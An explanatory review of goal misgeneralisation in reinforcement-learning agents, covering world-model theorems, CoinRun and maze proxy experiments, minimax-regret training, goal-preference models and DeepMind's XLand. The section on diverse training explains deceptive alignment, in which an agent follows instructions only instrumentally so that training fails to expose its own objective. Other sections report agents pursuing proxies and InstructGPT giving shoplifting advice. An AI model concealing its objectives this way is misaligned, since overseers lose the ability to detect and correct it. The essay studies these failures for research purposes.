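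The proof recovers the network from the points at which the agent's decisions change. For example, an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether a lamp is on. With probability q, somebody sets a switch to "up", and otherwise forces the lamp off. If the lamp is on with probability p when the switch is up, its overall chance of being on is q × p, and the best guess is "on" when this product exceeds one half. As q rises from 0 to 1, an optimal agent therefore changes its guess at q = 1/(2p), so a change at 0.625 means that p is 0.8. An observer can repeat the procedure with the switch down, and if p differs, the switch influences the lamp. The general proof works backwards through the network, one variable at a time.

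### Low regret across goals requires a model of the dynamics

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem in which goals vary instead of environments. The environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities for moving between them. The agent sees the current state in full and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ if, on every goal of up to n steps, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability.

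They prove that an observer can use the policy of any such agent to estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an action works half the time and the agent has a failure rate of 10%, the limit on the model's error is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The proof needs low regret only on a small subset of n composite goals.

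The estimate again comes from the point where the agent switches its choice. Suppose a door sticks, and pushing it works with an unknown probability. The observer asks the agent to push it 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, "at most r successes" and "more than r successes". Each goal begins with a different action, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. If pushing works 70% of the time, a good agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches about 70.

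Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals of every length, which violates the theorem's assumption. The observer still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, because the agents did well on average. An agent can evidently know its environment well and still fail at some goals.

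Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next moment while revealing nothing about the transition probabilities, since an agent can know which action is best without knowing how good it is. A very large collection of one-step instructions may therefore require less knowledge than a small collection of long ones.

Agents also learn different things from varied goals than from varied environments. Suppose that in training a green light always comes on at the same moment a gate opens. An agent can reach every possible goal in this world without knowing whether the light opens the gate or the gate turns on the light. It needs that knowledge only if somebody changes the world, for example by disconnecting the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that generalising to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than generalising to new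 goals. Training on more goals in an unchanging world is therefore not a substitute for training in varied worlds.

### Why these guarantees stop at their own boundary

Both theorems assume the good behaviour that a designer would like to establish. Richens and Everitt start with an agent that earns nearly the best possible reward under every shift in a large set, and the 2025 theorem starts with one that achieves nearly every goal in a large set. An agent that follows a helper to the wrong object has high regret, so it does not satisfy the assumptions. The theorems derive an agent's knowledge from its good behaviour, but they don't show which training produces that behaviour.

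These results also do not extend beyond the set of goals and shifts they assume. For any policy that meets the assumptions, there is another that acts identically inside the set and differently outside it. The second policy also meets the assumptions, so no conclusion that follows from them can rule it out. For example, an agent might follow every goal of up to 50 steps but pursue a proxy whenever it receives a longer one. Its policy would still encode an accurate model of the world.

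The model may even make matters worse, because Richens and Everitt's converse result covers any reward, including a mistaken one. An agent that understands doors, helpers and spheres has what it needs to reach the purple cube as efficiently as the purple sphere, and which one it goes to depends on how it interprets the instruction.

More recent work covers a more realistic range of agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that do not see everything, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) belongs to the same line of research on decisions under uncertainty. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), concerns decisions that affect the environment. However, a theorem about an agent's model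 of the world does not establish which goal the agent uses that model to pursue.

### Diversity as a remedy and as a risk

Diverse training would work if it made the intended reading the simplest rule that fits the training data, even if some accidental correlations remained. A policy that relies on a cue that sometimes fails has to learn exceptions, and these accumulate as the tasks become more varied, while the rule "take the object that matches both words" needs none. The same argument is the best reply to the rule that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed, because that rule has to keep track of where every training environment lies.

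However, simplicity favours the intended reading only where the cue varies. If every training room contains only one object of the requested colour, "take whatever matches the colour" is a shorter rule that also needs no exceptions. Which rules are simple also depends on the network, and experiments with coloured shapes have shown that this is hard to predict.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, raise a different worry, that diverse tasks may favour networks with objectives of their own. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for network weights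 that earn a high reward. The network it finds may be an optimiser too, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser.

Designers write the training objective, but the mesa-optimiser's own objective is whatever produced good results in training. If an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, its internal objective may be to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would then head for some other red object. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes choose not to have children.

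Training on diverse tasks favors a general search procedure over separate habits because each habit takes up space in the network. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network has room for 10,000 learned rules. With ten tasks, it can devote 1,000 rules to each. With 10,000 tasks, it has only one rule per task, so a single search procedure that serves all of them uses the space much better. The resulting agent is more capable in unfamiliar situations, which is the purpose of diverse training, but if its objective is wrong, it also pursues that objective more capably.

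For goal-conditioned agents, there is a good argument that training on many goals favours a search procedure that takes its objective from the goal input. A procedure with one fixed objective, such as reaching red things, would fail whenever the instruction asked for something else. On this view, a vast goal space prevents a fixed objective from taking hold, and mazes that always reward reaching a red door are a poor guide to these agents.

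This reply is strong against objectives that conflict with the instructions during training, but it does not cover two other cases. First, the agent still has to translate the instruction into an objective, and the translation can be wrong in the ways described above. For example, a planner that translates "purple sphere" into "purple" will competently find purple objects of any shape. Second, an agent may follow instructions as a means to some further end. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser deceptively aligned if it models the training objective well enough to pursue it for instrumental reasons without adopting it. Such an agent would obey every instruction for as long as obedience served its own objective, so training on additional goals would not expose it.

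It is uncertain how likely any of this is. Hubinger and colleagues describe the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as "very poorly understood", and they leave open whether a network needs to search in order to have a coherent objective. The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues supplies only part of what Hubinger's argument needs. They show that sufficiently general agents encode a model of the world, which planning requires, but they add that their proof does not establish that an agent uses the model to plan.

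Behaviour should show whether an agent plans or runs on stored habits. Suppose an agent has learned to read only the colour word, and experimenters put a purple cube in view but behind an unfamiliar obstacle, and the purple sphere in the open. An agent that runs on stored habits will probably take the sphere, or get stuck if it sets off for the cube. A planner that has settled on the cube will find its way around the obstacle.

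## Small experiments where the intended goal is known

Researchers can work out in theory which goals fit a set of training tasks, but they need experiments to find out which of those goals a network learns. They usually build a correlation into a small game, train an agent until it plays well, then break the correlation and watch what the agent does. They know both the intended goal and the proxy because they wrote the reward and planted the cue themselves.

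Nearly all of these agents have no goal input and pursue a single goal that the reward fixes. The experiments therefore measure how varied scenes affect the learning of one goal, and they apply to goal-conditioned agents only by analogy. An agent can learn to go to the end of the level if the coin is always there, just as a goal-conditioned agent can learn to go to a helper who always stands beside the requested object.

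### A coin at the end of every level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching the coin. A program generates each level. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the game for about two billion steps, then traced which parts of the picture raised or lowered its estimate of success. They found internal features that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To check the buzzsaw feature, they edited the network's weights so that it could not detect buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed.

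They also trained networks on fixed sets of levels of different sizes. Networks trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of those levels but only about 63% of new ones, whereas networks trained on 100,000 levels completed 99% of new ones. Two researchers judged whether each network's features made sense to a human. On average they accepted 20% of the features at 100 levels, 14% at 1,000, 68% at 10,000 and 84% at 100,000. The raters could sometimes guess which networks had trained on few levels, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues propose a "diversity hypothesis", which they call "highly unproven", that features people can interpret tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training is diverse enough at that level.

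The hypothesis is weaker than the hope behind vast goal spaces. It implies that diversity helps only with the things that vary in training. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the network had interpretable features for objects, while its features for finer visual detail seemed to be mostly memorised patterns of colour. The hypothesis also concerns what a network can recognise, which need not be what it pursues.

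Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Members of the same team also tested Hilton's published network on levels with a moved coin. It too generally ran past the coin to the end, although it had a feature for coins.

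The agents in this experiment had two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, so an agent that acted on those estimates would have stayed there. But the agent kept running right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Training on a single correct reward had produced two different proxies, "be at the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor. Inferring an agent's goal from its critic could therefore give the wrong answer, which is relevant to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning because it often trains a critic that takes the goal as an input.

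### How far the coin has to move

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and randomising it in more levels reduced this further. They also measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. Even the agent that had never trained with a moved coin missed it somewhat less often than accidental contact alone would explain, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

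Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and training algorithm, averaging over ten training runs, and found no such influence. The original agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They then varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. The program placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so this agent had trained with only three positions.

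This is the most encouraging result for the view that diverse training helps. It was enough that the agent regularly lost some reward in training by following the rule "run to the end", so the training levels did not have to cover the test situations. "Go to the coin" was then the simplest remaining rule, and it happened to be right everywhere.

Achieving the same in a maze took much more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse kept going to the corner after they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Performance on mazes with randomly placed cheese improved as the region grew, but the mouse relied on location until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. One possible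 reason is that when the cheese is near the corner, a mouse that goes to the corner first and then looks around takes only a few extra steps, so it loses little reward.

In both games the experimenters knew which cue to vary. The CoinRun results suggest that training in a few rooms with the helper beside the wrong object could help a goal-conditioned agent follow its given goal much more reliably, but they are no evidence that adding more requested objects would.

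### Correlations that no object carries

The coin's position is easy to vary once somebody thinks of it, but some planted correlations are harder to notice because they come from the agent's own progress. In Monster Gridworld, one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one each time a monster hits it. It can pick up shields, and a collision then destroys both the shield and the monster. The best plan is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

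One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. Diversity solved the problem here too, but it came from longer episodes. Varying every object and goal would have left the correlation in place if every episode had still ended after 25 steps.

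In Tree Gridworld, the agent learns continuously, with no separate training phase. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it chops so badly that any improvement brings more reward, so its experience fits "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". It then becomes good enough to clear the forest. In most runs, the agent went a long time with almost no reward before it learned restraint. When the experimenters set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the trees never came back. No amount of the agent's earlier experience could have distinguished the two goals, because they lead to different results only once the agent is skilled enough to clear the forest.

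In Keys and Chests, a maze game by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting keys is a proxy for the goal that also helps the agent achieve it. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the corner of the screen. Goal-conditioned agents learn intermediate steps like this for every goal, and an agent could come to value one of them for its own sake, whichever goal it is given.

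Shah and colleagues also describe an assistant that learns from Alice's past bookings how much weight she gives to a flight's price, its stops and whether it flies at night. In each of two bookings, she took a non-stop night flight over a cheaper night flight with one stop and a daytime flight with one stop. Suppose her true weights are −1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. These weights explain both choices, but so do +1, −5 and +2, which describe a customer who likes expensive flights and night flights. When all the flights on offer are non-stop, an assistant with the second set of weights books the worst one for her. More bookings of the same kind would not correct this, but a single choice between two non-stop daytime flights at different prices would settle the sign of the price weight.

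### An instruction against a pattern

In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the system did receive its task in words. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to work out expressions such as x + y − 3. The model was supposed to ask the user for the value of each unknown and then give the answer. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns.

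Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask a redundant question such as "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt told it to give the result once all the values were known, so in asking, Gopher followed the pattern in the examples rather than the written instruction. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

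This comes close to a conflict test, and Gopher followed the pattern in its examples instead of the written goal. However, the examples were part of the prompt, so a reader could argue that they also belonged to the goal input. Gopher is also an old model (2021), and the experiment has one task and one pattern, so it is weak evidence of how often models follow such patterns over their instructions. It does show that a system can correctly use a goal stated in plain words in neighbouring cases and still fail where a feature that never varied in its examples conflicts with that goal.

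### Choosing the levels by regret

Moving the coin by hand works only if somebody suspects that its position matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having the training program search for the revealing levels instead. They describe a game as the set of levels its generator can produce, with a true goal and a proxy goal defined on the same levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than a fixed amount C short of the best possible score on the true goal. In their mouse example, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

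Distinguishing levels appear with a small probability α in training and a larger probability β in deployment. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that fully pursues the proxy loses at most α on average in training, so it can remain after training whenever α is within the tolerance ε. In deployment, some such policy loses more than β × C on average.

The remedy is to change the training objective to minimax regret, which favours the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst mix of levels an adversary could choose. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. One mouse always goes straight to the corner. Another always goes for the cheese but is clumsy and fails in 3% of mazes, wherever the cheese is.

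| | Average reward in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, clumsily | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The first mouse has the higher average reward, but the second has the lower worst-case regret. The share of revealing mazes, those with the cheese elsewhere, does not affect the worst case, because the adversary can choose such a maze every time.

The second theorem makes this exact. Because the policy observes the whole level, some policy acts optimally in every level and has a worst-case regret of 0. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix in deployment, so it cannot lose more than ε by following a proxy. When the policy cannot see everything, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee weakens by that amount. It also weakens, in proportion, if the adversary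 finds only approximately the worst levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training methods in three grid games. In the first, the cheese usually lies in the corner of a maze. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents with no such levels and with nothing else. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels only.

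The baseline, domain randomisation, draws its levels from a fixed mix. In the dish maze, a mix with about 1% distinguishing levels was enough, while the other two games needed about 10%. Two other methods approximate the adversary. Prioritised level replay keeps a stock of levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and trains on those with the highest regret. ACCEL is more flexible because it also makes small random changes to the levels in its stock and keeps the variants with high regret.

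Both methods usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above their share in the original mix. In the corner maze, every version followed the cheese when that original share was 1%, while domain randomisation still failed. Some versions followed it at even smaller shares. When the experimenters moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, the better-trained agents found it in a larger part of the maze, while the weaker ones found it only in some places.

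The results depended heavily on how the program estimated regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and what the agent earned. The researchers tried two ways of finding the best achievable reward. One used an algorithm that solves each level exactly, which is possible only because the games are small. With these exact values, ACCEL remained robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. The other used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level, which designers can do in any game. This worked in the two cheese games but failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. Distinguishing levels in that game had ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely earned a high reward in them by luck. The program then treated the agent's poor results as the best possible and selected other levels.

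### What the guarantee needs

The theorem applies only to levels that training can include, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as an assumption. The space of levels therefore has to contain distinguishing levels, though the designer does not have to recognise them or know the proxy. When the original mix had none, the methods that replay and edit levels also failed, because the edits in the main experiments could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the edits could do this, which in effect enlarged the space of levels, ACCEL learned the intended goal even from a mix with no distinguishing levels.

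These experiments also assume that the reward is correct in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, but these are often the unusual cases where designers make mistakes. Shah and colleagues give a possible example. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store. They suspect that it had trained mostly on harmless questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it is harmful" lead to the same answer. But the people who compared answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. If so, the model learned what it was rewarded for, and training on more harmful questions under the same instructions would have reinforced the fault.

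No agent in these experiments received a goal, but the theorem can also cover agents that do. A level can consist of a scene and an instruction, and the true goal can be "do what the instruction says", provided the reward program has access to the instruction. In the room with two objects, an agent that follows the helper would then have high regret whenever the helper stands beside the wrong object. An adversary that can move the helper will produce such rooms even if no one specifies that helpers matter.

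The problem with estimating regret would probably get worse as the goal space grows. If an agent has never achieved a goal, its highest and present rewards for that goal are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero and the program would neglect the goal. A very large goal space contains many such goals. The agent fails at some because they are hard and at others because it misreads them, and the estimate is zero in both cases.

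### Which feature of a goal an agent learns to want

In the minimax-regret experiments, the experimenters defined the proxy in advance. When two features of a goal always occur together in training, the reward does not determine which is the goal and which is the proxy, so the question is which one the agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it followed colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained the same result in a simplified game with 5 × 5 mazes and no dead ends. In mazes this small, an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is weak evidence of a preference. The paper therefore plots each agent's preferences alongside its capability.

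Brown and Young studied such preferences on a much larger scale, with 298 agents. The agents navigate 8 × 8 mazes, which they see as images. An agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for every other step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The goal objects combine three colours (red, black and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the 8 red and black objects, which gave 96 more. They trained the other 190 agents with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze.

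To measure preferences, the researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 test objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes. Training did not determine what an agent should do when it had a choice, so its choices could have been erratic.

The agents' preferences were mostly consistent across pairs of objects. Brown and Young's model gives each object a score for each agent and assumes that the agent chooses A over B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A scores 2 points higher than B, the agent should pick A 88% of the time. If B also scores 2 points higher than C, the agent should pick A over C 98% of the time, so the scores predict choices on pairs that were not used to fit them. On held-out pairs from the 108 agents trained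 without distractors, the model correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time.

The cross had the most influence of all the features, and black had the least. Brown and Young attribute the general advantage of shape over colour to the tendencies of convolutional networks, which their agents use to process images. But the agent that preferred the yellow gem also had a convolutional network, so this type of network does not by itself determine whether an agent favours shape or colour.

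### Old goals after new training

After the second stage of training, agents still valued the features of their first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the cross shape, agents valued it more than if only the second goal had had it, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than agents without the earlier training did. Training on the same two goals in reverse order could produce clearly different preferences.

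Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by a list w of 10 numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the 4.8 million weights of the actual network. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ marks which features the object has and S is a matrix that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. Training on a goal raises its value until it reaches a ceiling of 1/τ, where τ is a fitted constant. If training runs to the end, the new list is

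w + ((1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ.

The bracket contains the difference between the ceiling and the goal's current value, and the rest divides that difference among the goal's features. Suppose the ceiling is 4, all features learn equally fast, none affects another, and the agent starts from zero. It trains on a red cross and then on a black cross.

| | Red cross only | Red cross, then black cross | Black cross only |
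|---|---|---|---|
| Value of red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Value of cross | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Value of black | 0 | 1 | 2 |

After the first stage, the black cross is already worth 2 because it is a cross. The second stage adds only 2 more, split evenly between "cross" and "black", so "black" gains half of what it would have gained alone. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. This simplified agent now values the red cross at 5 and the black cross at 4, so when both are present, it picks the red cross, the goal of its earlier training, 73% of the time.

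The matrix S also accounts for the preference for shape. If an agent learns shape twice as fast as colour, training on a red cross leads it to assign 3.2 of the 4 points to "cross" and 0.8 to "red", because it splits the points in proportion to the squares of the learning speeds. It should then choose a black cross over a red diamond 92% of the time.

Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents. Their model predicted the agents' choices better than versions that left out interference between features, left out memory of the first stage, or ignored the order of training. When fitted to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two, which is the harder test. The version that ignored order came close to the full model, so the order of training had a real effect but explained only a small part of the differences between agents.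 Each agent was trained only once, all of them used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, and the model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values.

None of these agents could receive an instruction such as "go to the black cross". If they could, and training had taught them to follow it reliably, their preferences would matter only when the instruction left the choice open. But developers often train goal-conditioned agents in stages too, first on recordings or broad data and then on particular tasks. A preference learned in an early stage could persist and conflict with the goal input in scenes where later training never put the two in conflict. Brown and Young's method might help predict which preferences to test, though they have applied it only to agents without a goal input.

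### Varying the number of goals

These experiments vary the share of revealing levels, the places where the reward can lie, the length of the episode and the sequence of goals. None of them compares how well agents trained on different numbers of goals follow their goal input. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Starace that gives reinforcement-learning agents written task descriptions as goals, in the hope of steering them towards the intended goal. That study tests whether goal inputs help, which is a separate question from whether the number of goals matters.

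A direct test would need little more than the room with a helper. Experimenters could train agents with 2, 20 and 2,000 possible target objects, with the helper beside the requested object in half of the rooms and absent from the others. They could then test the agents with the helper beside the wrong object. If the agents trained with 2,000 goals took the requested object more often, the number of goals would have helped even though the helper and the instruction never conflicted in training. If all the agents followed the helper equally often, more goals would have taught them only to use the instruction when there was no helper.

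Two confounds could easily spoil the comparison. A larger set of objects usually produces more rooms in which several objects share a colour or shape, and these rooms can reveal by chance that the agent has misread the instruction. An experimenter who did not count them could mistake the effect of a higher share of distinguishing tasks for an effect of more goals. Also, if training lasts the same number of steps, each goal gets a thousandth as much practice with 2,000 goals as with two, and an agent that is bad at reaching an object may follow the helper because that is easier.

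Brown and Young report one finding that favours training on many goals. Agents whose training goals had a wider variety of features went on to pursue more kinds of objects. This makes an agent without a goal input less selective. In an agent with one, standing preferences spread evenly over many features might interfere less with the instruction than a strong preference for crosses would. But the preference for the helper differs, because the helper has the same relation to the requested object in every room where it appears, whichever object that is, so training on each new goal in those rooms would strengthen the preference.

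## XLand: reinforcement learning on generated goals

Unlike the agents in those small games, DeepMind's XLand agents received their goal as an input, and a program generated hundreds of thousands of goals. XLand is a simulated 3D world in which up to three players walk around, pick up objects with a beam, and compete or cooperate. Each player has a first-person view and a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player from the world for three seconds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated time.

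### How the program writes a goal

An XLand goal describes a state of the world, and the agent earns one point for every step on which the description is true. Stooke and colleagues build these descriptions from four yes/no relations:

- near: two things are at most a metre apart.
- on: a player or an object touches a floor of a particular colour.
- see: a player has something in view, or nothing blocks the straight line between two objects.
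- hold: a player is carrying an object.

The relations apply to nine objects (cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple and yellow), to the agent and its opponent, and to coloured floors. This gives 212 relations, such as "the black sphere is on the orange floor", and the program can also negate each one. It joins up to three relations with "and" to make an option, and up to three options with "or" to make a goal. For example, the agent can meet one goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or by being near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it.

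The reward for goal g in state s is

r_g(s) = max_i min_j φ_ij(s),

where φ_ij(s) is 1 if relation j of option i is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only if every relation in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. A game gives each player its own goal, which the other players can't see. In hide and seek, one player has to see the opponent and the other has to stay out of sight.

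A small vocabulary produces a vast space of goals. There are roughly 1.6 million ways to choose three relations out of 212, and each relation can be negated or not, which makes about 12.5 million options. Combining three options gives about 3 × 10^20 goals, though some of these contradict themselves. Stooke and colleagues more cautiously put the totals at over 10^18 goals and over 10^37 two-player games. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent of the final generation played roughly 700,000 games, which is less than one in 10^31 of the possible games.

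An agent can handle the rest only by learning the relations and how they combine. If a typical goal contains three relations, each of the 212 appeared in about 10,000 training goals. XLand is therefore a good test of whether an agent can combine familiar relations in new ways, but not of whether it can understand a new one.

The program also tends to give the two players related goals. To write a two-player game, it picks three relations, copies them with the colours exchanged, and builds both players' goals from these six. If the agent's goal concerns cubes, its opponent's goal probably does too. The held-out games come from the same program and share this regularity. The researchers rejected any training game that matched a held-out game, even if only the colours differed, and any training world that matched a held-out world. This rules out memorised solutions, but the agent could still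 rely on the shared regularity.

### Why the agent has to read its goal

By the goal-blind formula, the gain from reading the goal depends on how poorly the scene predicts it, and XLand's scenes predict it very poorly. Each test world contains 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Goals never mention one of the shapes, a flat slab, so nine objects can be the target. If the goal is "hold X" and X is equally likely to be any of the nine, an agent that ignores the goal succeeds one time in nine. Stooke and colleagues generated the training worlds similarly, so roughly the same odds should apply in training.

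With all the objects present, an agent that reads only the colour or only the shape also has three candidates for every "hold" goal, so it succeeds a third of the time. The program varies the objects' sizes at random too, so the agent can't learn that "sphere" means "small".

Memorising the worlds doesn't help either. The 700,000 games took place in about 4,000 worlds, an average of 175 per world. A world starts in the same arrangement for every game, so an agent that recognises it still has to find out which game it is playing.

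The way the researchers chose worlds could have linked terrain to goals. They developed many of the worlds by training an agent only to reach one particular yellow object, and keeping the worlds where it succeeded in some attempts but fewer than half. This could easily have favoured worlds that hide yellow objects in awkward places. But when the researchers reused the worlds for other games, they placed objects at new random positions, which removes most of this risk.

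In XLand, another player takes the place of the helper who stands beside the requested object. The program spreads its test games evenly from fully cooperative to fully competitive and generates its training games in a similar way, so an agent that copied the other player would succeed in some games and fail in others. The sphere-visiting agent never had this kind of variation, because its training partner was always right.

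The incentive is weaker for other kinds of goal. If a goal lists three options, each naming a different object to hold, an agent that grabs one object at random succeeds a third of the time. An agent could also satisfy many "near" goals by carrying many objects to one place, or many "see" goals by looking out from a high point. But gathering objects takes much of a two-minute episode, and the agent earns points only while its goal is satisfied, so an agent that reads the goal still earns considerably more.

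Because XLand hides the reward, the agent has to judge from its observations whether it has succeeded. In one test, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without bringing the black and yellow cubes near each other. It rearranged the cubes for about 50 seconds until they happened to satisfy the goal, and then left them there. Stooke and colleagues also sorted the network's internal states into 900 clusters. A state's cluster predicted whether the agent was earning reward, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on rewarded and unrewarded states) of at least 80%. The best explanation is that the network compares what it observes with the goal it has received.

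### The goal as a query

The part of the agent's network that keeps a running memory of the episode does not receive the goal. It processes the images and the forces on any object the agent is holding. A separate part converts the goal into a list of 256 numbers, which an attention module then uses as a query. The module divides the memory into pieces, scores how well each piece matches the query, and passes on an average weighted toward the pieces with higher scores. The policy uses this average to choose actions.

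A network of this kind benefits from remembering all the objects it passes, because any of them might matter to some goal. If the goal is "hold the purple sphere", the module can give more weight to the parts of the memory about the purple sphere. The network also predicts whether each relation in the goal is currently true, and these predictions form part of the query.

The design makes the goal easy to use, but it does not guarantee that the network uses it. If the trained network computed the same weights for every query, the policy would ignore the goal. The memory also depends partly on the goal, because the goal influences what the agent does and therefore what it sees. For example, after an agent has carried the purple sphere for a minute, its memory will mostly contain information about that sphere.

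The module also runs separately on each option of an "or" goal and estimates how much reward the agent would earn by pursuing only that option. If the estimate for one option is higher than the estimate for the whole goal, the network switches to that option. Stooke and colleagues describe an agent that could earn reward by placing a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At first the sphere was out of sight, and the estimate for the floor was the highest. About two and a half seconds into the episode, the sphere came into view, its estimate jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to it. The agent chose between the options set by the goal according to what it saw.

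### A filter that checks for skill

At any point in training, most tasks in XLand are of little use, because the agent either solves them already or never scores. Stooke and colleagues therefore filter the proposed tasks. The agent plays each one ten times, and so does a control policy that chooses its actions at random. A task enters training only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent seldom gets a high score, so the task is not too easy.
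- The agent is likely enough to beat the control, so the task is not too hard.
- The control scores poorly, so the reward does not come by accident.

Population-based training adjusts the thresholds for these conditions during training. Several agents train side by side with different thresholds, and a copy of a stronger agent, with slightly altered settings, regularly replaces a weaker one.

The control policy is supposed to guarantee that the agent's actions affect its reward, but it can't guarantee that the goal input affects those actions. Suppose a yellow sphere lies in plain view at the top of a ramp, and every goal that comes with this world is "hold the yellow sphere". An agent that fetches whatever it sees scores about 800 points without reading the goal. The control rarely gets up the ramp, so it scores about zero and the task passes the comparison. A more useful control for this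 purpose would be the same agent given a goal from another task. If it scored just as well with the wrong goal, the task would give it no reason to read the right one.

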